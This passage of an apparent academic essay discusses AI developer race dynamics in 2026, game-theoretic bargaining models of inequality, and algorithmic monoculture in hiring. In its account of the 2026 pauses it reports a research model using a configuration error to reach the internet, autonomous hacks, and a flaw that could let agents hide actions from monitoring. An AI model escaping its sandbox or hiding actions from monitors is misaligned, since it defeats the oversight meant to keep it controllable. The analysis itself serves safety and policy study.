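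From early April, Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped work on most new features. By early summer, most teams had met the conditions for returning to their old work. Gizmodo's *Anthropic says it hit the brakes on AI testing following autonomous hacks* notes that, at about the same time, the company said it would not release Mythos to the public because of cybersecurity concerns.

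Developers have sometimes held back without first being publicly embarrassed. But apart from the decision on Mythos, which was public in April, the evidence comes mainly from Anthropic's own account, published when the company had good reason to show that it had been careful. Parts of it also support the race account. A company that builds training environments faster than it can inspect them is putting speed ahead of precaution, whatever it does later. Anthropic also says that its reviewers sometimes dismissed warnings about flawed environments as false alarms, which left those environments in training longer.

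### The pauses from July to November

Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in research systems where they could run code or use tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, disclosed a further two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the company's latest models intended for deployment. OpenAI's largest planned run was still on hold, while smaller training runs and evaluations continued.

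OpenAI had a separate concern about Astra, a model it was preparing for release. On 7 August the company said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the framework's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. In *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached this level but judged its safeguards good enough for release, with the most advanced cybersecurity functions limited at first to a group of testers. OpenAI had restarted the large training run on 28 August, but some smaller experimental runs were still on hold.

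Anthropic's pauses that summer were also partial. It stopped external cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, briefly stopped its own, and suspended the riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. By 31 August both kinds of testing and most reinforcement learning had resumed, but some high-risk environments remained suspended pending manual review or better monitoring.

OpenAI stopped again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. During the pause, it used teams of AI agents to look for ways out of its research systems and fixed the flaws they found. On 28 September it also halted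 the rollout of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its own researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

The longest announced delay in training came on 30 November, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had put off the start of pretraining for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the early stage in which a model learns general patterns from a very large dataset. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic was moving more than 100 technical staff from work on more capable models to projects that included alignment. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, the company also paused the general release of new advanced models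 and will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research later ones. Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the delay.

### More freedom, or only a brief stop?

These events may show that developers have more freedom than the race account allows. No regulator ordered the pauses, and they were expensive. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" and estimated that its new monitoring takes about 20 per cent of the computing power used to run the models it monitors. That expense continues after training resumes. Amodei also spoke of "costly delays".

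OpenAI also seems to have kept a promise when it was inconvenient. Its *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during the development of any model that reaches the Critical level, even if the company never plans to release it. OpenAI wrote this rule before any of its models had reached that level. When Astra came close, the company slowed the work, and it did not invoke the clause about less careful rivals in either of its two main posts on the subject.

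Holding back may also be less of a disadvantage than it is in the models. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic's shares jumped on the news of the November delay, less than two weeks after the company's stock market debut. If investors or customers will pay more when a developer is careful, speed isn't the only way to gain an advantage. But one day's share price is weak evidence. Investors might have been reacting to something else in Amodei's long essay, or might have thought a six-week delay was too short to matter.

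The other reading is that developers stopped late and started again soon. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the pause announced in August was the first time OpenAI had stopped any development over safety. The company told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but it had stopped some work immediately after that incident, and its post lists the incident as one of two reasons for the changes. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* adds that the pause was only partial, since much of the company's other work continued.

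The pauses are also short compared with the delays in the race models. Six weeks is less than 3 per cent of the 51 months that a common rule adds in Gan's example, where all the labs would prefer the slower pace. These figures are only illustrative, so they can't show that Anthropic should have waited longer.

The pause may have been short simply because the repairs took 11 days, but this is hard for outsiders to judge. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had since fixed all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this.

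A company that withholds a model from the public gives up sales, but it won't necessarily fall behind its rivals if it can still use the model for its own research. Anthropic's decision not to release Mythos is therefore weaker evidence against the race account than its decision to postpone pretraining, which delays the next model.

The timing of a pause's disclosure also matters, because in Armstrong and colleagues' model of a two-team race, one team's caution helps much more if the other team can see it and trusts it. OpenAI revealed its two-week training pause after it had ended, and Anthropic described its own after most of the work had resumed, so in each case the other firm had little chance to slow down in response. Anthropic's November announcement left more time for a response, because the delay still had weeks to run.

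The closest laboratory evidence is Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, in which players tended to copy an opponent's risky moves. If developers behave at all similarly, visible restraint might spread the way recklessness does. But those players saw each other's choices every round, while a company has to decide whether to believe what a competitor says publicly about its own choices.

Like that experiment, the record of real firms has no comparison case without rivals. The race account is about how careful firms would be with fewer or more distant competitors, and nobody can observe OpenAI in 2026 without Anthropic. Firms might cut corners to save money even without competitors, or pause during a fierce race to avoid lawsuits or to stop their own models from damaging their systems.

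On balance, the 2026 record rules out the crudest version of the account, in which competition leaves a developer no choice but to continue. It fits a milder version fairly well, because the firms stopped when there was an obvious problem to fix, kept the pauses in training to days or weeks, and avoided open-ended promises to wait while others moved ahead. Anthropic's November delay fits least well, because no incident prompted it. If the company extended it for many months while close rivals kept training, that would be a serious problem for the account.

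### Whether talk of a race helps to cause one

The race account may also affect the behaviour it describes. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that describing AI development as a race is dangerous even if nobody is seriously racing. People who think they are in a race may skimp on safety and treat potential partners as opponents. If others see them hurrying and hurry too, a race that did not exist at first can become real.

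In Armstrong and colleagues' model, more enmity between two teams can turn a safe race into a dangerous one without any change in the technology. Talk that made the teams more hostile could therefore be enough to create the danger.

Anthropic's February policy may be a real example. The company gave up an unconditional promise because it thought rivals were likely to press on without strong protections, although this had not yet happened. A rival that read the new policy could reasonably conclude that Anthropic would not wait for it, and so have less reason to wait itself. There is no evidence that any rival reasoned this way. In his November essay, Amodei calls for a slower pace but also insists that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first" (quoted in Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

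One reply is that the competition is real whatever anyone calls it. Developers want the same customers and investors, and a firm that stopped using the word "race" would still lose business to a faster one. People also have to describe a collective action problem before they can agree on a solution. In the same document, Anthropic weakened its own promise and argued that outside bodies should judge the safety of every leading developer's systems.

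Which side is right depends on what the firms stand to gain and lose. Changing the language alone would achieve little in a true Prisoner's Dilemma, but in a stag hunt, which depends on trust, persuading everyone that a race is inevitable could be enough to start it. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's warning therefore matters most in the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model, where the same two firms could settle into either racing or holding back.

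## Whether the two mechanisms are the same, and who loses by each

The housing market that traps Sandy and a race between AI developers persist for a similar reason. People respond sensibly to what everyone else is doing, and anyone who acted differently on their own would change little and might suffer for it. Two small games show how far the similarity goes.

### Two small games

In the first game, two developers each choose whether to take care or to race. The payoffs account for both the prize and the danger. If both take care, each gets 3. If only one races, it gets 4 and the careful one gets 1. If both race, each gets 2.

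In a Prisoner's Dilemma between two developers, a developer whose rival takes care gets 4 by racing and 3 by taking care. If the rival races, the developer gets 2 by racing and 1 by taking care. Each does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 2, when both could have had 3 by taking care. An agreement to take care would help both, but someone would have to enforce it, since either could get 4 by breaking it while the other kept it.

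In the second game, members of two groups meet in pairs to divide 10 units of something, such as the proceeds of work they did together. Each person demands 4, 5 or 6 units. If the demands add up to 10 or less, each person gets what they demanded. If they add up to more, both get nothing. The table lists the first group's payoff first.

| | Second demands 4 | Second demands 5 | Second demands 6 |
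|---|---|---|---|
| **First demands 4** | 4, 4 | 4, 5 | 4, 6 |
| **First demands 5** | 5, 4 | 5, 5 | 0, 0 |
| **First demands 6** | 6, 4 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Suppose the first group has settled into demanding 6 and the second into demanding 4. A member of the second group who demands 5 gets nothing, because 5 and 6 add up to more than the 10 available. A member of the first group who demands 5 gets one unit less than before, and that unit goes to waste. So nobody gains by changing alone. Unlike the race, this arrangement wastes nothing, and the first group would lose a unit if both groups demanded 5.

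Both situations are Nash equilibria, so no party in either can gain by changing course alone. But both developers would gain from ending their race, while the group favoured by the unequal split has a reason to keep it. An equal split, once reached, would hold without enforcement, since anyone who asked for 6 would get nothing, whereas two careful developers would always be tempted to race again.

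The contrast is less neat when one developer is well ahead. Suppose that when both race, the leader gets 3.5 and its rival 1.5, with the other payoffs unchanged. Both still race, but the leader now prefers the race to mutual care, which would give it 0.5 less. The rival would gain 1.5 from mutual care, though, so it could pay the leader to accept it. In the bargaining game, the second group gains exactly what the first group loses, so no payment could leave both better off. A race can be ended to everyone's advantage because it lowers the combined payoff, even if some racers do better out of it than others.

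### How an unequal split takes hold

The bargaining game doesn't explain how one group came to demand 6. In *Why Natural Social Contracts are Not Fair*, the philosopher Cailin O'Connor (2022) surveys models in which people play the game many times and learn by repeating demands that have worked well for them or copying people who are doing well. Her example uses demands of 3, 5 and 7, but the reasoning is the same.

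In a population without groups, people usually learn to ask for half, because that is the only demand everyone can make without waste. But they can also settle into a mixture of demands. Suppose pairs of people are dividing 10, and a third of the population always demands 6 while the rest always demand 4. Those who demand 4 always get it. Those who demand 6 succeed two times in three, so they also average 4. Nobody does better by switching, but everyone gets less than the 5 they would get if all asked for half.

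If people belong to visible groups and can treat outsiders differently from insiders, an unequal split between the groups no longer wastes anything. LSE's *If Evolution Favours Fairness, Why Does Inequality Persist?* gives the example of star-bellied sneetches who always demand 60 per cent from blank-bellied ones, who always demand 40. The visible difference between the groups can be meaningless.

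A small accident can be enough to start this. A demand for 4 always succeeds, but a demand for 5 fails whenever the partner demands 6. Demanding 4 therefore yields more on average than demanding 5 once more than a fifth of partners demand 6. Demanding 6 would yield even more only if more than two-thirds of partners demanded 4. So if slightly more than a fifth of one group begin, by chance, by demanding 6, the other group may learn to demand 4, and then 6 becomes the best demand for everyone in the first group.

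Groups can start out identical and end up unequal without anyone planning it. That possibility matters more here than its frequency, which depends on the model. In a 2001 model by Robert Axtell, Joshua Epstein and Peyton Young, groups most often reached an equal split but regularly reached unequal ones too. Cochran and O'Connor (2019), in *Inequality and Inequity in the Emergence of Conventions*, studied whether people come to get equal rewards for equal contributions, and found inequity much more likely than equity.

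An unequal division between groups depends on people sorting one another into kinds and acting on the difference. A race does not require such groups, because two identical developers will race if the payoffs favor it, and neither has to notice what kind of person runs the other.

### Why the same groups get less

Disadvantage doesn't fall on different groups at random, as we would expect if accidents of learning were the whole explanation. O'Connor's survey describes several reasons for this. The most important is power, which these models usually represent by what a person gets if a bargain fails, called their fallback.

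So far, everyone's fallback has been zero. Suppose members of the first group instead get 3 when a bargain fails, perhaps because they have savings. Someone with no fallback does better to ask for 4 than for 5 once more than a fifth of partners demand 6. For someone with a fallback of 3, that doesn't happen until more than half of partners demand 6. In a model by Justin Bruner and O'Connor, the group with the better fallback tends to get the larger share, because its members have less reason to give in.

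A larger share now can also give a group a better fallback later. In O'Connor's model of this feedback loop, one group always ended up persistently ahead, usually the one that had started with more power. Such power can have sources other than money. A review of O'Connor's 2019 book *The Origins of Unfairness* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews says that gendered violence also creates and enforces unequal fallbacks. LaCroix and O'Connor found that a whole group can benefit when only a few of its members are powerful, because people who have learned to give way to those few may give way to the rest.

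A group can also lose out by being small. If people meet at random and one group makes up a tenth of the population, its members meet outsiders in about nine encounters out of ten, while majority members meet outsiders in about one out of ten. The minority therefore learns to deal with the majority faster than the majority learns to deal with it. Often the minority learns to make safe, low demands, which the majority then learns to exploit. The minority can gain the advantage instead where high demands yield more on average, but O'Connor argues that poorer groups tend to avoid risk and so settle quickly for less.

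In *On the Stability of Racial Capitalism*, Kofi Bright, Gabriel and colleagues, including O'Connor (2025), ask why racial categories so often mark who gets less. Theorists of racial capitalism hold that racial hierarchy helped capitalism to survive and spread. Kofi Bright and colleagues suggest that racial categories suit this purpose because they are easy to recognise, hard to change and passed from parents to children.

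They used simulations to test how much these features matter. In one, two groups of 20 agents bargained and copied the more successful members of their own group. When agents also had a 1 per cent chance of copying an agent from the other group, including its visible marker, discrimination disappeared. Either the groups learned to treat each other fairly or all the agents ended up with the same marker. In another, members of a powerful group could choose which of two markers to respond to, and they learned to use the more reliable one.

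There are historical parallels. European colonies often passed laws that banned racially dominated groups from wearing certain clothes or jewellery, which kept the markers reliable. In the United States, the "one drop rule" counted anyone with any Black ancestry as Black, which prevented the mixed-race children of slave owners from inheriting their fathers' property or status.

The simulations explain why a hierarchy would favour markers of this kind, but they include nothing specific to capitalism, such as factory ownership or wages. A caste society could produce the same results. Support for the link to capitalism has to come from the historical evidence, which Kofi Bright and colleagues also draw on.

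An unequal split also creates a collective action problem among the people who get less. If more than a sixth of the second group held out for 5, members of the first group would do better to ask for 5 too, because demands for 6 would fail too often. But each person who holds out gets nothing at first, while those who keep asking for 4 lose nothing and can share in the gains later. More people have to hold out to change a more unequal norm. With O'Connor's split of 7 to 3, more than two-sevenths of the group would have to do so.

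The two mechanisms are therefore different, but one can help to sustain the other. The garment trade also combines them. Factory owners undercut each other in something like a race, and this helps to maintain a much more unequal bargain between the workers and everyone further up the supply chain.

### What the games leave out

O'Connor acknowledges the limits of these models. The philosopher Charles Mills described a "racial contract" that white people made among themselves, under which they conquered, enslaved and killed others. In most of the models, by contrast, people meet freely and bargain. Giving one group a worse fallback partly represents coercion, but enslaved people are not offered a bargain that they could refuse.

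The models also show only what could have happened. O'Connor answered "maybe" when Nautilus asked whether they play out in the real world, and said that they at least show how easily inequity can emerge. The laboratory evidence is mixed. People who play the bargaining game in experiments ask for half almost every time, even when they might gain by asking for more. But one experiment found that smaller groups tend to do worse as bargaining norms develop. So the models are probably roughly right about the conditions for inequity, though people may favor fairness more than the simulated agents do.

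The race game has a different gap in that it leaves out the people who would suffer if a developer's gamble failed. It includes only the racers, and its payoffs are assumed.

### Injustice or misfortune

Even a complete account of who loses would not settle whether anyone has been wronged. Wolff distinguishes structural harm from structural injustice, and he would call both results harms until someone gave a reason to think them unjust.

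The philosopher Robert Nozick held that a distribution of wealth is just if it came about by just steps from a just starting point. In the simpler bargaining models, nobody is forced to bargain or to accept a particular demand, so the steps look just by his standard. Yet one group ends up with more only through accidents of learning. O'Connor takes this as evidence against judging a distribution by its history. A follower of Nozick could answer that the group with less has had bad luck but has not been wronged.

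David Estlund asks what the victims may fittingly feel. Victims of an injustice can resent it and have a complaint to make, but victims of a misfortune can only regret it. Someone who stubs a toe on a stone may be furious with it, but the stone hasn't wronged them. Estlund assumes that a structural injustice must justify resentment, at least when nobody has a good excuse, and asks whether a social structure could ever justify resentment by itself.

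His main argument against it uses natural disasters. Suppose some business owners prefer to hire men, just as many prefer to hire women, and many have no preference. A pandemic then happens to kill most of the owners in the last two groups, so employers as a whole now favour men. If nobody has a grievance about the effects of a pandemic, then this pattern alone can't justify one. Likewise, if a flood could have produced a split of 6 and 4, then something besides the split itself must make it a wrong.

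Estlund also thinks that Young stopped looking for culprits too early. Young shows that Sandy's landlord and the letting agents behaved decently, but says less about lawmakers, lobbyists and voters. People can be at fault for what they failed to do, for carelessness, and for things they did long ago. If a builder ignored the safety code decades ago and the building collapses today, the builder has wronged the people inside, even if he is dead. Much of what we call structural racism might be traced to wrongdoing in the same way.

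People may well be at fault for leaving the structure as it is, but that fault can't explain what made the structure unjust in the first place, because their duty to change it is supposed to arise from its already being unjust.

Estlund doesn't rule out purely structural injustice, but he thinks that individual fault may account for most of the convincing cases, and that anyone who considers the remaining cases unjust must explain what makes them wrong and not just bad. In a later talk, *Is Purely Structural Wrong an Illusion?*, Estlund (2025) suggested that these cases seem wrong because they look very much like the results of wrongdoing and lead us to ask who benefits, just as a ledge can feel dangerous when we know it is safe.

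Collins, in *Rage Against the Machine*, replies that Estlund wrongly treats a structure as a state of affairs that could have had various causes. She thinks Young and Haslanger mean something more like a machine, an object that lasts through time and consists of people in roles. A hurricane can destroy a town, but it isn't made of people whose choices keep it going. Collins argues that we can therefore resent a structure without blaming its members one by one. The people in it hear our anger and may change what they do. Similarly, a head of state can apologise for something the state did centuries ago without admitting personal guilt.

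This is a good account of how anger at patriarchy differs from anger at the weather, but it is less useful for deciding which structures deserve the anger. Wolff's traffic jam also consists of people whose choices keep it going, and drivers who heard complaints about it might take the bus. Collins relies on Young and Haslanger to say which structures are unjust, so Estlund could still ask what makes them unjust.

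### People outside the race

These tests give different results for the racers and for everyone else. If two developers race and end up with 2 each instead of 3, neither has much of a complaint against the other, because each chose to race, hoped to gain by it, and treated the other the same way. Their loss is much like that of the drivers in Wolff's traffic jam.

People who don't build AI didn't enter the race, but they would suffer from a disaster along with the developers and can't opt out of that risk. An agreement that suits the developers might not suit them. All three labs in Gan's example would prefer the common rule to racing, but it still leaves a 6 per cent risk of catastrophe, which someone with no share in the prize might think far too high. To bystanders, the race looks more like the unequal bargain, because making it safe enough for them could require the developers to give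 something up.

Young's definition seems to fit this case, because the race threatens a very large group with deprivation or worse and widens the options of those who stand to profit. Some of Wolff's conditions fit this case better than others. A worldwide catastrophe would hit rich and poor alike, so the harm wouldn't fall only on people who are already badly off. Gross disproportion is a better reason for calling the race unjust, if developers run a serious risk of disaster to gain a few months on a rival.

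Estlund's test supports the same conclusion. Suppose an asteroid had the same chance of killing everyone as an AI race. People would have good reason to fear the asteroid but nobody to resent. With the race, they could resent the developers, who can hardly claim they didn't foresee the danger, since they publish policies about it. The bystanders' case therefore depends less than Sandy's on the idea that there can be a wrong without culprits.

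The developers might answer that it would be useless for only one of them to show restraint. Collins discusses a similar example from Estlund. A patient will die unless one doctor cuts him open and another sews him up, but neither doctor is willing. Each can say that doing their part alone would be pointless. Both refuse because the patient is Black, so their attitudes are wrong even if neither acts wrongly.

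Whether developers can use this excuse depends on which game they are in. In a stag hunt, a developer can honestly say that it would take care if it could count on its rival to do so. It can't say this in a Prisoner's Dilemma like the first game above, because there it does better by not taking care even if its rival does. It could still support an enforced agreement that bound them both, and refusing one would be hard to excuse.

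One objection is that new technologies nearly always put some people at risk without their consent, as cars did to pedestrians. Lack of consent therefore can't be enough to make a risk unjust, or hardly any new technology would be allowed. Bystanders may also gain a great deal from AI, for instance through better medicine, in which case developers are not taking risks purely for their own benefit. The complaint has to be that the risk is out of proportion to what bystanders can expect to gain, or that they have no say in how large it is.

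### Is it domination?

The second of these complaints is close to what political philosophers call domination. On Philip Pettit's influential account, as Estlund puts it, one party dominates another if it can interfere in the other's affairs with impunity. In the imaginary town of Plainville, a hurricane destroys the police force for several years, so stronger residents could mug weaker ones without fear of punishment. On this account, they dominate the weaker residents even if they never mug anyone.

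By this standard, it doesn't matter whether AI developers are well-meaning or whether a disaster ever happens. If a few firms can decide how much danger everyone else lives with, and nobody outside can stop them or hold them to account, then everyone else depends on their good will. If the firms took more care, people would be safer but just as dependent. That dependence is the reason to call the situation domination, and the argument is strongest for people in countries with no AI developers. Americans can at least vote for politicians who promise to regulate American firms.

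One objection is that exposing people to risk is not the same as interfering in their affairs. A reckless driver endangers pedestrians but doesn't control what they do. Plainville's muggers could pick out a victim and make demands, whereas a developer that skimps on testing isn't trying to make anyone outside the race do anything.

A more serious objection is that the racers may not have the power that domination requires. In *Where is the Injustice in Structural Injustice?*, a critique of McKeown's work, Bufacchi (2024) warns against inferring domination too quickly from power, or power from favourable outcomes. He borrows Keith Dowding's example of a Supreme Court with six conservative judges and three liberals. Each judge has one vote and so the same power as any other, but together the six conservatives can get whatever they want on ideological questions, so a group can be powerful even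 if none of its members is.

Racing developers are not much like those six judges, who get their way because they agree. The developers end up with a result that none of them wants. If one developer can't reduce the danger by stopping, and together they can't manage to stop, it is odd to say that they have power over how much danger the public faces. They may be as unable to reduce it as everyone else, though they earn much more.

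This objection depends on the race being as hard to escape as the developers say. The pauses of 2026 suggest that a large developer has some freedom to slow down, and an enforceable agreement might be possible if the leading firms and their governments wanted one. The word "domination" fits better the more freely developers could stop. It also fits a firm that resists outside control better than one that fails to achieve control on its own.

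The label affects what would count as a solution. A safe enough AI, whoever had built it, would answer the bystanders' complaint if that complaint is only about risk, but not if it is about domination, because someone else would still be deciding on their behalf. But calling the situation domination doesn't settle whether it is an injustice. Plainville's weaker residents are dominated because of a hurricane, and Estlund would say that they have no grievance until someone does wrong. The bystanders' case also doesn't have to rest on domination, since Young's definition treats the threat of deprivation as enough.

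### Whether safety leaves the unequal bargain in place

Some critics think that AI safety makes structural injustice harder to see. Deepak P. (2024), in *AI Safety*, argues that the governments and companies promoting the idea in 2023 were mainly concerned with systems that behave unexpectedly or do visible damage. But an AI system might reject a job applicant for reasons correlated with her race or sex while working as its makers expected, without any interference from hackers. If the system doesn't explain its decision, she can't prove what happened, so the harm stays invisible and the system can still pass as safe.

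Deepak P. concludes that harmful AI could gain a "veneer of safety". The examples include racist policing programs, discriminatory insurance pricing and software that sets low wages for gig workers. As a remedy, Deepak P. wants more transparency about a system's code and data, the objectives built into it, and the reasons for each decision. The American executive order of 2023 required developers to share safety results with the government, which is much less transparency than Deepak P. wants.

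Chen (2023), in *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"*, makes a similar case from American history. He draws on the political scientist Naomi Murakawa, who studied how the Truman administration tried to protect Black Americans from white mobs by promising a right to safety from "lawless violence". Murakawa argues that this promise made lawful state violence seem legitimate, so reformers came to ask whether the police followed proper procedures, and the policy helped fill America's prisons. Chen fears that AI safety will likewise reduce critics to checking audits and reports, when they want to challenge constant surveillance and the declining power of workers.

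Neither critic shows that this has happened. Chen offers an analogy and agrees that AI should be safe. Deepak P. sees a shift in the European Union's AI Act from protecting people's safety to making AI "safe", but the evidence is the wording of a press release, and the same sentence says that AI must respect fundamental rights. The criticism does fit some of the safety literature. For example, Shah and colleagues leave structural risks out of their technical strategy, and their definition of those risks doesn't single out harm to disadvantaged groups.

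The obvious reply is that a catastrophe would harm marginalised people too, perhaps most of all, since people with little money have the least protection. On this view, preventing it is one of the best things anyone could do for them. Deepak P. called AI safety necessary in the article's full title and could accept this argument, because the disagreement is about the problems that safety leaves unaddressed.

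Suppose two groups in the bargaining game divide 10 units, 6 to one and 4 to the other, but there is a 20 per cent chance of a catastrophe that leaves nothing to divide. On average, the first group gets 4.8 and the second 3.2. If AI safety removed the danger and changed nothing else, they would get 6 and 4. The second group would be better off, as the reply claims, but the gap between the groups would grow from 1.6 to 2 and the norm behind it would remain, as the critics claim.

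With a 20 per cent risk, an equal split with the danger still present would give each group an average of 4, so the second group would gain as much from equality as from safety. With a 10 per cent risk it would gain more from equality (4.5 against 4), and with a 30 per cent risk it would gain more from safety (4 against 3.5). These averages treat losing one's life like losing one's income, which probably makes safety look less valuable than it is. The second group may also not have to choose, because a safe world with an equal split would give it 5.

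Safety would raise the first group's average from 4.8 to 6, but an equal split would cut it to 4. This may explain the enthusiasm for AI safety among the heads of large technology companies, which Deepak P. finds suspicious. Like everyone else, they would be better off without a catastrophe, and they could prevent one without losing their advantage, so they need not be using safety as a disguise.

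## Cases that both accounts claim

Some harms seem to belong to both accounts. When many employers use the same hiring model, an AI ethicist may ask who can no longer find work anywhere, while an AI safety researcher may worry that one fault will affect all the employers at once. People in both fields also study how humans could gradually lose influence over the economy and the state, and how today's social harms could add up to a catastrophe.

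### Ten employers with one model

Suppose ten employers each have a 30% chance of wrongly rejecting a qualified applicant. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten reject her is 0.3^10, or about 6 in a million. If they all use one model, which makes the same error each time, the chance is 30%. In both cases she gets three wrong rejections on average, and an auditor who examined any one employer would find the same error rate.

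Kleinberg and Raghavan's *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) began the formal study of this situation, known as algorithmic monoculture. The name comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a whole crop of similar plants. Kleinberg and Raghavan mention the danger to applicants, but their main result is that employers can lose too.

In their model, two firms each hire one person, in random order. Each firm can rely on its own recruiter or on a slightly more accurate algorithm that both can buy. If both use the algorithm, the firm that hires second has to take the algorithm's second choice. If it used its own recruiter instead, it would get the recruiter's first choice whenever that differed from the algorithm's, and a first choice is usually better than a second.

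For example, suppose two firms each hire one of three candidates, who are worth 10, 5 and 0. A recruiter ranks the best candidate first 57 per cent of the time, and an algorithm does so 60 per cent of the time. Under the Mallows model, a standard description of ranking errors that Kleinberg and Raghavan discuss, each firm's average hire is worth 6.21 if both use recruiters and 6.18 if both use the algorithm. If only one firm uses the algorithm, its average hire is worth 6.38 and its rival's is worth 6.14. Each firm therefore does better with the algorithm whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if both had used recruiters, as in the race between two developers. The loss is only about 0.03, and it disappears if the algorithm ranks the best candidate first more than about 61 per cent of the time.

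Later modeling papers differ on how much this matters. Peng and Garg's *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (2023) finds that firms can lose much more when there are many of them. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) finds that results improve drastically if firms take their rivals into account and don't all interview the top scorers. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in the kind of market it studies.

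### Who keeps losing

Kleinberg and Raghavan measure welfare by the total quality of the people firms hire. That total can stay the same while some qualified applicants fail everywhere, as long as equally good people fill the jobs. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) measure the harm to applicants directly. They divide the share of people who fail everywhere by the share expected if each system failed independently. A result of 1 means the systems fail the same people no more often than expected by chance. The ten employers sharing one model would score about 51,000.

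Bommasani and colleagues expected systems that share components to fail the same people more often. In one test, they trained models for different tasks, such as predicting employment and predicting health insurance coverage, either on the same people's records or on separate samples from the same source. The models trained on the same records generally had more failures in common. Error rates were nearly identical under the two approaches, so checking accuracy would not have revealed the difference.

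Adapting models from a shared general-purpose model had mixed effects on how many failures they had in common. In tests on photographs of celebrities, the adapted models shared fewer failures than models trained from scratch.

Language models make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. Each question had three wrong answers, so two models that both erred would pick the same one a third of the time by chance. On average, they did so 60 per cent of the time. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when different companies had built them. An employer who avoids the model a rival uses may therefore still get similar decisions from another company's model.

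Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring. If 20 firms each interviewed a random quarter of applicants, about 0.3 per cent of applicants (0.75^20) would get no interview. When each firm instead used a randomly chosen language model to rank real CVs, about 20 per cent got none. Some of these rejections may have been correct, because the CVs were poor fits for the job.

Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, asked which applicants lose most. They gave ten language models from different developers a job vacancy and two candidates' profiles, and had each model choose whom to interview. They then varied the name and graduation year on one profile to suggest a different race, sex or age. They counted a candidate as systemically excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose that candidate less than half the time. If each model independently had an even chance of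 favouring either candidate, a given candidate would be systemically excluded about 1 per cent of the time.

The actual rate was 5.6 per cent for base models, which are trained only on large amounts of text. It rose to 17.3 per cent after post-training, the later stage that prepares a model for use. Among post-trained models, the average rate was 20.1 per cent for candidates over 40 and 14.5 per cent for younger ones. Race and sex mattered less, and the models tended to prefer black and female candidates.

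These percentages don't estimate how many people would be out of work. Every test had one winner and one loser, so ten flawless models would always agree and exclude about half of the candidates. Bone and colleagues think the overall increase came mainly from post-trained models agreeing about skills and qualifications. The age gap is more worrying, because it appeared when the profiles differed only in details such as graduation year. The models were also fairly small, and they read short summaries instead of full CVs.

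A shared model doesn't reduce the number of jobs. In another simulation by Kim and colleagues, 60 applicants competed for 30 jobs, so 30 went without jobs whichever method the firms used. The people who got jobs were happier with them when firms shared a model, because several firms wanted the same people and those people could choose. Applying widely also helped less. Sending 30 applications instead of one made an applicant about seven times as likely to get a job when firms ranked people at random, but only about twice as likely when they shared a model. This reduces the advantage of people who have time to send many applications, but it leaves people whom the model ranks low with little they can do to improve their chances.

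As with the grading curve, the number of places determines how many people lose, and monoculture can make them the same people every time. Bommasani and colleagues find this troubling partly because of the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson's view that people in a just society relate to one another as equals. Someone turned down by ten employers who decide independently will probably have better luck eventually, but a low rating from a shared model can keep hurting a person's chances from one job search to the next.

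Young's definition covers only some of these people. It covers older workers, because they are a large group and the same models that threaten their prospects improve those of younger applicants. But Bommasani and colleagues found that shared failures were more marked for individuals than for racial groups. A few people might be turned down for every job because of some quirk in a model and have nothing else in common. Their position would be much like Sandy's, yet Young's definition would exclude them because it requires a large group.

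### One fault in many places

In AI safety, the main danger of a shared model is that it can fail everywhere at once, as with the ten hospitals that relied on one diagnostic system. Kleinberg and Raghavan quote the legal scholars Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale, who made a similar point about lenders. The lenders' methods of judging credit had grown alike, and they failed together when economic conditions changed.

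Shared errors can also defeat the checks meant to catch failures. Developers often use one language model to judge another's answers. If the judge would have given the same wrong answer, it marks that answer as correct. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the judge's own company. A second model is therefore a weaker safeguard than it appears. If two models each miss 10 per cent of dangerous faults, together they would miss 1 per cent if their errors were independent, but 10 per cent if they missed the same faults.

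If one of the ten employers replaces the shared model with an independent method that has the same error rate, the qualified applicant's chance of being rejected everywhere falls from 30 to 9 per cent (0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09). One employer can therefore prevent most of the exclusion, so exclusion hardly passes the single-agent counterfactual test. The same switch does little to prevent simultaneous failure, because the other nine employers still fail together if the shared model breaks down.

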